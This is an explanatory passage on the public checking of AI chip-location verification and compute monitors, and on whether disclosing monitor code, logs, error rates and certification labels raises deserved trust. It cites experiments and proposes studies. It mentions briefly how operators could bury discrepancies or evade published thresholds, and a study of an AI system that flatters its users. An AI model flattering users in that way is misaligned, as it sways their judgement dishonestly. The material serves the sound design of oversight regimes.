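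None of this can show that the rest of the chip has no back door. A modern AI chip has billions of transistors, and an open location protocol describes only one small function. Nvidia's denial and China's accusation are both about the whole chip, and outsiders can't easily check either one. A chip without a location check could also hide a kill switch, so adding the check gives a buyer somewhat more to inspect but doesn't create the basic problem of trusting a foreign manufacturer.

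### What the public could check

Regulators could publish the protocol, the software that runs on the customer's machine and the software on the landmarks without giving smugglers much help. Outsiders could then look for faults in how the chip signs its replies or how the server measures time. Hiding the formula for distance would achieve nothing, because it follows from known physics.

They could also publish error rates, which matter because false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. Suppose 1,000 chips out of a million are in the wrong country. If the system flags all of them and 1 per cent of the rest, it raises almost 11,000 flags and only about one in eleven is correct. If it flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, about half are correct. BIS has very little money and staff for investigations, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*,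 so the false alarm rate could decide whether the system is useful. Companies under suspicion would also have a fair claim to know how often the system is wrong.

A fully public system would let anyone send a chip a challenge and time the reply. But then anyone with a few servers could roughly locate every chip, including those used by armed forces. Chips should therefore answer only approved landmarks. The recorded delays are also sensitive, because delays to three or four landmarks could narrow down where a secret data centre is. A regulator could publish totals by country and let auditors compare them with the private delay records.

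The public could still test the system with chips whose owners agreed to take part. A university could register a chip, move it across a border without telling the regulator, and check whether the system detected the move. Enough of these tests would provide an independent measure of the system's error rates. They would be less useful for measuring how well it detects smugglers with stolen keys, unless the testers also hired specialists to try to extract keys.

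Private keys and exact addresses have to stay secret. Armed forces in particular want to keep their addresses from rivals. Leads under investigation should also stay secret for a while, because a smuggler who learns that the regulator has noticed a missing chip can destroy records and move the other chips. US authorities already rely on this kind of secrecy. They have hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Smugglers can know that such devices exist, but the tactic works best if they don't know which shipments contain one.

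The regulator could publish how often a chip must report but keep secret how long it waits before investigating a silent one, as with the data centre's public limit and secret margin. A smuggler who knew that the regulator waited until a chip had been silent for 30 days would know how long they had to move a shipment.

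## Does openness make people trust a monitoring regime more?

A regulator that publishes its chip-tracking protocol and error rates probably hopes that people will trust the system more. People might say in a survey that they do, or they might act on that trust, for example by accepting a report that a rival has complied. Neither response shows that the system deserves their trust. If a monitor misses half of all violations, publishing these details should make readers suspicious, and it does harm if it persuades them to rely on the monitor instead.

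### O'Neill's objection

In *Trust and Transparency*, one of her 2002 Reith Lectures on BBC radio, the philosopher Onora O'Neill accepted that openness can improve trust but argued that it can also give people more ways to deceive the public. Officials may write less candidly if they know that outsiders will read everything they write, and readers who receive a flood of unsorted information may be unable to pick out what is false. On this view, the threat to trust is deception, and keeping something secret does not necessarily deceive anyone.

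Both problems could arise in the data centre. If the operator's staff know the public will read the log, they might record an awkward discrepancy as "reading under review". They could also publish it accurately among a million routine entries, where nobody would find it.

The usual reply is that O'Neill's objection applies to the volume of disclosure and much less to disclosure that people can check. An operator could publish 10,000 pages of assurances that nobody can test, while a 64-character hash of its log lets others detect if the operator later changes an entry. This is compatible with O'Neill's position, because she wanted people to place their trust selectively, after asking questions and weighing the answers. The reply is weaker on candour, since a hash can't make staff write honest entries.

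### Explaining an algorithm and opening it up

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) tested different amounts of openness on 103 people taking an online course. Learners graded each other's essays, and an algorithm corrected the grades for harsh or lenient graders. One randomly chosen group saw only their final grade. A second group also read a short explanation of the correction, and the rest saw the explanation, their original grades and the adjustments. All the learners then answered questions about their trust in the process, and Kizilcec combined the answers into a score from 0 to 6.

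| What the learner saw | Trust if the grade was lower than expected | Trust if the grade was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation, original grades and adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Averaged over everyone, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust. Among learners who saw only their grade, those disappointed by it trusted the process about one standard deviation less than the others. This gap disappeared when learners also saw the explanation, but returned when they were given the extra figures as well. Kizilcec suggests that the figures confused people or drew their attention back to the bad grade.

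The six groups averaged only 17 people each, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Learners also read in the explanation that the algorithm corrected for bias, which may have reassured them more than the technical detail did. Nobody checked the grades against an expert's, so the experiment couldn't show whose trust was deserved. Still, a company that a monitor has just flagged is in much the same position as a disappointed learner. It will probably want to know how the monitor reached its result, and a file of raw readings might only give it more to dispute.

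Publishing code gives people access to an algorithm without explaining its decisions. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested the effects of access and explanation separately in two cases, a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation had a stronger effect on trust than access did, and some of the effect extended to trust in the human official, but the results differed between the two cases. In China, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, also found that explanation increased trust, but access mattered too. Access may therefore reassure some people who would never read the code, though a regulator can't rely on it to do so.

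The content of an explanation may matter less than the fact that someone offered it. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) report two experiments, the second with 1,005 people, in which every form of explanation they tried increased trust and related behaviour. They suggest that people may respond to seeing the government make an effort. In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) report a survey experiment in France, Germany and Italy in which a non-technical explanation made people modestly more willing to let algorithms decide, mainly by improving their attitude to the systems and less by changing their beliefs.

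Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people who merely believed they could look up an explanation of an algorithm felt they understood it better, even if they never read the explanation. This feeling could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A link to a monitor's source code might have the same effect on people who never click it, so the regulator might gain their trust whether the code was good or bad.

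### Audit labels and certificates

Few people will read an audit report, so researchers have tested whether a simple label can increase trust. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with fictional AI systems. In the largest, 846 people in a sample designed to represent the UK population read about a system that sorted job applications or recommended music. Some saw a certification label and a note that a panel of experts had checked the system. The label raised trust in the system's competence from 4.27 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale, and intention to use it from 3.40 to 4.04, increases of roughly 0.7 and 0.4 standard deviations. The higher stakes of sorting job applications made no measurable difference.

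The comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label", which may have sounded like a warning. Part of the gap could come from lower trust in the uncertified system. People who had seen a certified system also rated the competence of a different, uncertified one lower than other participants did (3.92 against 4.21). If a regulator certified monitors slowly, people might trust honest operators less while they waited for certification.

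The size of the effect also varied between experiments. The same simple label on the same fictional recruitment system raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points in the first experiment (128 people) and by 2.06 points in the second (232 people). Both experiments recruited people through social media and direct messages. The third experiment is a better guide because its sample was larger, but it too measured only what people said they would do.

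In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 people rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with traffic-light-style trustworthiness labels. Better ratings increased trust and intention to use the products. People treated products without a label much like those with a middling one. They could therefore trust an untested product more than one whose label showed a poor result, which is a reason to make such labels compulsory.

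Other experiments found little or no effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser to invest. The adviser was either a human or one of three versions of an AI system: one with no quality assurance, one with a certificate from the well-known German testing organisation TÜV, and one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly.

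| AI adviser | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Belief that one understands it, from 1 to 5 | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| Certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically proven | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |

The small differences in trust and investment could easily be due to chance. The proof's only clear effect was that people thought they understood the adviser better. But each form of assurance came with an accurate caveat, such as that the certificate didn't ensure that the system worked correctly. These caveats may have cancelled out the reassurance, but they also make this a fairer test of an honest label than an experiment in which experts simply approve the system.

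Who issues a label seems to matter. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals of trust on AI systems generally had no effect, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted mathematical verification, although they understood seals for it least. A new AI regulator may therefore gain little from certifying its own monitor, because people who distrust the regulator will distrust the certificate too.

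### What people say and what they do

Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for observing their behavior. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people with an AI system that flattered its users. Labels warning of the flattery reduced stated trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far the AI's advice swayed people. Similarly, a public warning about a monitor's gaps could lower its survey ratings without changing how officials use its reports.

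Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, came closer to measuring whether trust was deserved. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Some participants knew nothing about the systems' quality, while others saw how accurate each one was. Seeing the accuracy didn't make people use AI more often, but it helped them avoid the bad systems. The benefit was enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when most of the systems were bad.

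A further group saw each system's accuracy and the quality of the data behind it. They avoided the bad systems but still handed over only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. This cost them about 20 per cent of what they could have earned. These results favour publishing a few figures about a monitor that people can act on, such as the share of test violations it catches. They also suggest that a regulator shouldn't judge disclosure by whether overall trust goes up.

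Having to disclose information can also change how people act. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that restaurants improved their practices when their hygiene grades became prominent. But public report cards in healthcare led providers to select patients by risk. Similarly, an operator that knows outsiders will study its monitor may maintain it better, or may move its riskiest work to areas the published figures don't cover. If the operator maintains the monitor better, openness makes the regime more trustworthy, even if surveys show no change in trust.

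### Contact-tracing apps

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several governments published the code of apps that warned people who had been near an infected person. Germany published the code of its Corona-Warn-App before launching it in June 2020, and people downloaded the app millions of times within days. But the app also kept its records of contacts on people's phones, and Germany advertised it heavily, so the number of downloads can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

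Australia launched its COVIDSafe app in April 2020 and published the app's code about two weeks later. Millions of people had already registered by then, so publication can't have persuaded them to register, although a promise to publish might have. In 2021 Singapore required people to use its app, or a small device that did the same job, to enter many public places. After that, people had to comply to get in, so their use of the app was little evidence that they trusted it.

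Singapore's government had assured people that it would use the app's data only for contact tracing, but acknowledged in January 2021 that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. Reading all of the app's code would not have revealed this, because police access depended on the law. People who ask whether they can trust an AI monitor will also want to know who can use its data, and for what.

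Comparing countries can't separate the effect of open code from the effects of privacy design, publicity, legal pressure and fear of the disease. A health authority could have isolated the effect of open code cheaply by randomly sending people one of two invitations, identical except that one mentioned the published code, and comparing how many in each group installed the app.

### Trusting the people who read the code

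Very few citizens will ever inspect a monitor's code or logs, but they can rely on others who do. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" And What They Mean for Transparent AI* that most people benefit from encryption without understanding it, because specialists can examine the designs, report faults and get them fixed. They think this kind of scrutiny matters most for technologies that people can't avoid, such as banking, even when customers don't ask for it.

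A rough calculation shows why publication alone adds little. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a monitor has a serious flaw, and that competent reviewers would find such a flaw 70 per cent of the time. If reviewers look and find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7 per cent

If the code is online but there is only a one in ten chance that anyone competent has read it, the lack of reported flaws reduces the chance that one exists only to about 19 per cent. Citizens therefore need to know who reviewed the code, what they examined and whether they could have published unfavourable findings. A regulator could publish those facts along with the code.

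The finding about trust in the institution behind a seal supports part of this account, because people seem to gain confidence from someone they already trust. Web users rely on other people's checks without noticing, since their browsers reject certificates that aren't in public logs. This is evidence that expert checking can protect people who know nothing about it, but not that it makes them feel more trust, which it may not need to do.

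Experts can also lend a system more credibility than their work supports. Tausch and colleagues describe earlier research in which online shoppers took a seal certifying a seller's business and security practices as a promise about product quality. People might similarly read "independent experts have checked the monitor" as "the AI is safe". The statement beside a label should therefore list what the reviewers did not test.

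### When reviewers find a serious flaw

When reviewers publicly report a flaw, people learn that the monitor has a weakness and that the review can find one. The effect on trust depends on what they doubted beforehand. Someone who assumed the software was sound should trust it less, but someone who suspected the reviewers were there for show has learned that they look hard and can speak freely, and might reasonably trust the next version more than the first.

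Experiments have mostly tested failures that people encounter while using a system, when experience tends to affect trust more than a certificate does. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises a study in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification at first made them more trusting and less vigilant, but these effects faded once they had used the system. Tausch and colleagues told participants that the adviser had either gained 10 per cent a year over five years or lost 3 per cent a year. This changed their trust substantially, whereas the type of assurance had made almost no difference.

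A loss of money is different from a warning that arrives before any harm, so the Swiss voting system is a closer comparison. After outsiders exposed its flaws, the authorities extended public review instead of abandoning it, though this doesn't show what voters thought. On the web, people kept using certificates after browsers rejected the companies that public logs had exposed. A regime can survive the discovery of a failure if it has a way to remove or repair the part that failed.

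The regulator's response to faults probably matters too. If it had promised that openness would prevent faults, the first one would look like a broken promise. The regulator could more accurately say beforehand that reviewers will find faults, and then publish how long each repair took.

### What regulators and rival states need

The experiments above tested students, consumers and citizens, so they don't show how a regulator or a foreign intelligence service would respond. A regulator has technical staff and legal powers, and has to decide whether to renew a licence or open an inquiry. It needs the right to inspect the site and evidence that would stand up in court, such as signed records and test results it can repeat. A friendly explanation that reassures the public may be useless for these decisions.

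A rival state will want its own inspectors and equipment it has examined, because it will assume the other side might have prepared the evidence to deceive it. It won't accept a label from the other side's auditors or rely on published code alone. Even its own inspectors and examined equipment may not be enough, as Norway's team found in the 2010 warhead exercise, though its hosts were friendly.

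A government's statements about its trust are also weak evidence. It may believe a report in private but reject it in public to gain an advantage in negotiations, or praise a treaty it is preparing to leave. Its behaviour is more informative, such as whether it keeps its own computing within the agreed limit after the monitor reports that the other side has done so.

Public evidence can still help two governments that have better evidence of their own. Leaders may have to defend an agreement before a parliament that can't see classified reports, and they could cite a public log or a joint statement by both sides' experts. Public evidence like this would also make it harder for either government to misrepresent the monitor's findings to its own citizens.

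### How to test an open monitor

None of the experiments described here opened a monitor's code or logs to its participants. They tested explanations, labels and statements about quality, so applying them to an AI monitor is an extrapolation. A direct test could give people monthly reports from a simulated data centre and let them bet small sums on whether the operator had really complied. The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four versions:

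- The monitor reports only "compliant" or "not compliant".
- Its code and logs are also online, with no information about who has read them.
- The code and logs are closed, but an independent auditor has checked them.
- The code and logs are online, and named reviewers have published what they found.

Half the people in each group would get a monitor that catches 90 per cent of violations, and the other half one that catches 50 per cent. The auditors and reviewers would actually examine the software, so their findings could differ between the two. The researchers would ask participants how much they trusted the monitor, record who opened the code or logs, and compare the bets. If publication raised bets on both monitors equally, it would have increased trust without helping anyone tell the good monitor from the bad one. Supporters of publication hope it would make people bet more on the good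 monitor and less on the bad one.

The study would have to be large. The warning-label experiment used 0.15 standard deviations as its smallest effect of interest. A study needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For *d* = 0.15, that is about 700 per group, or 2,800 for all four. Detecting whether disclosure affects the good and bad monitors differently would take more people, or many bets from each person.

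In a later round, the researchers could announce that outsiders had found a serious flaw. They would tell some participants that the regulator had fixed the flaw within a week, and others that the regulator had denied it for months. The participants' next bets would show whether a prompt fix restores trust and whether people who could see the code react differently from those who couldn't.

Regulators and inspectors would need a separate exercise, because there are too few of them for a survey. The organisers could plant a fault in half the copies of a monitor, then ask several teams to examine the copies, some with the code and logs and some without. They could then compare how often each team approved a faulty copy or rejected a sound one.
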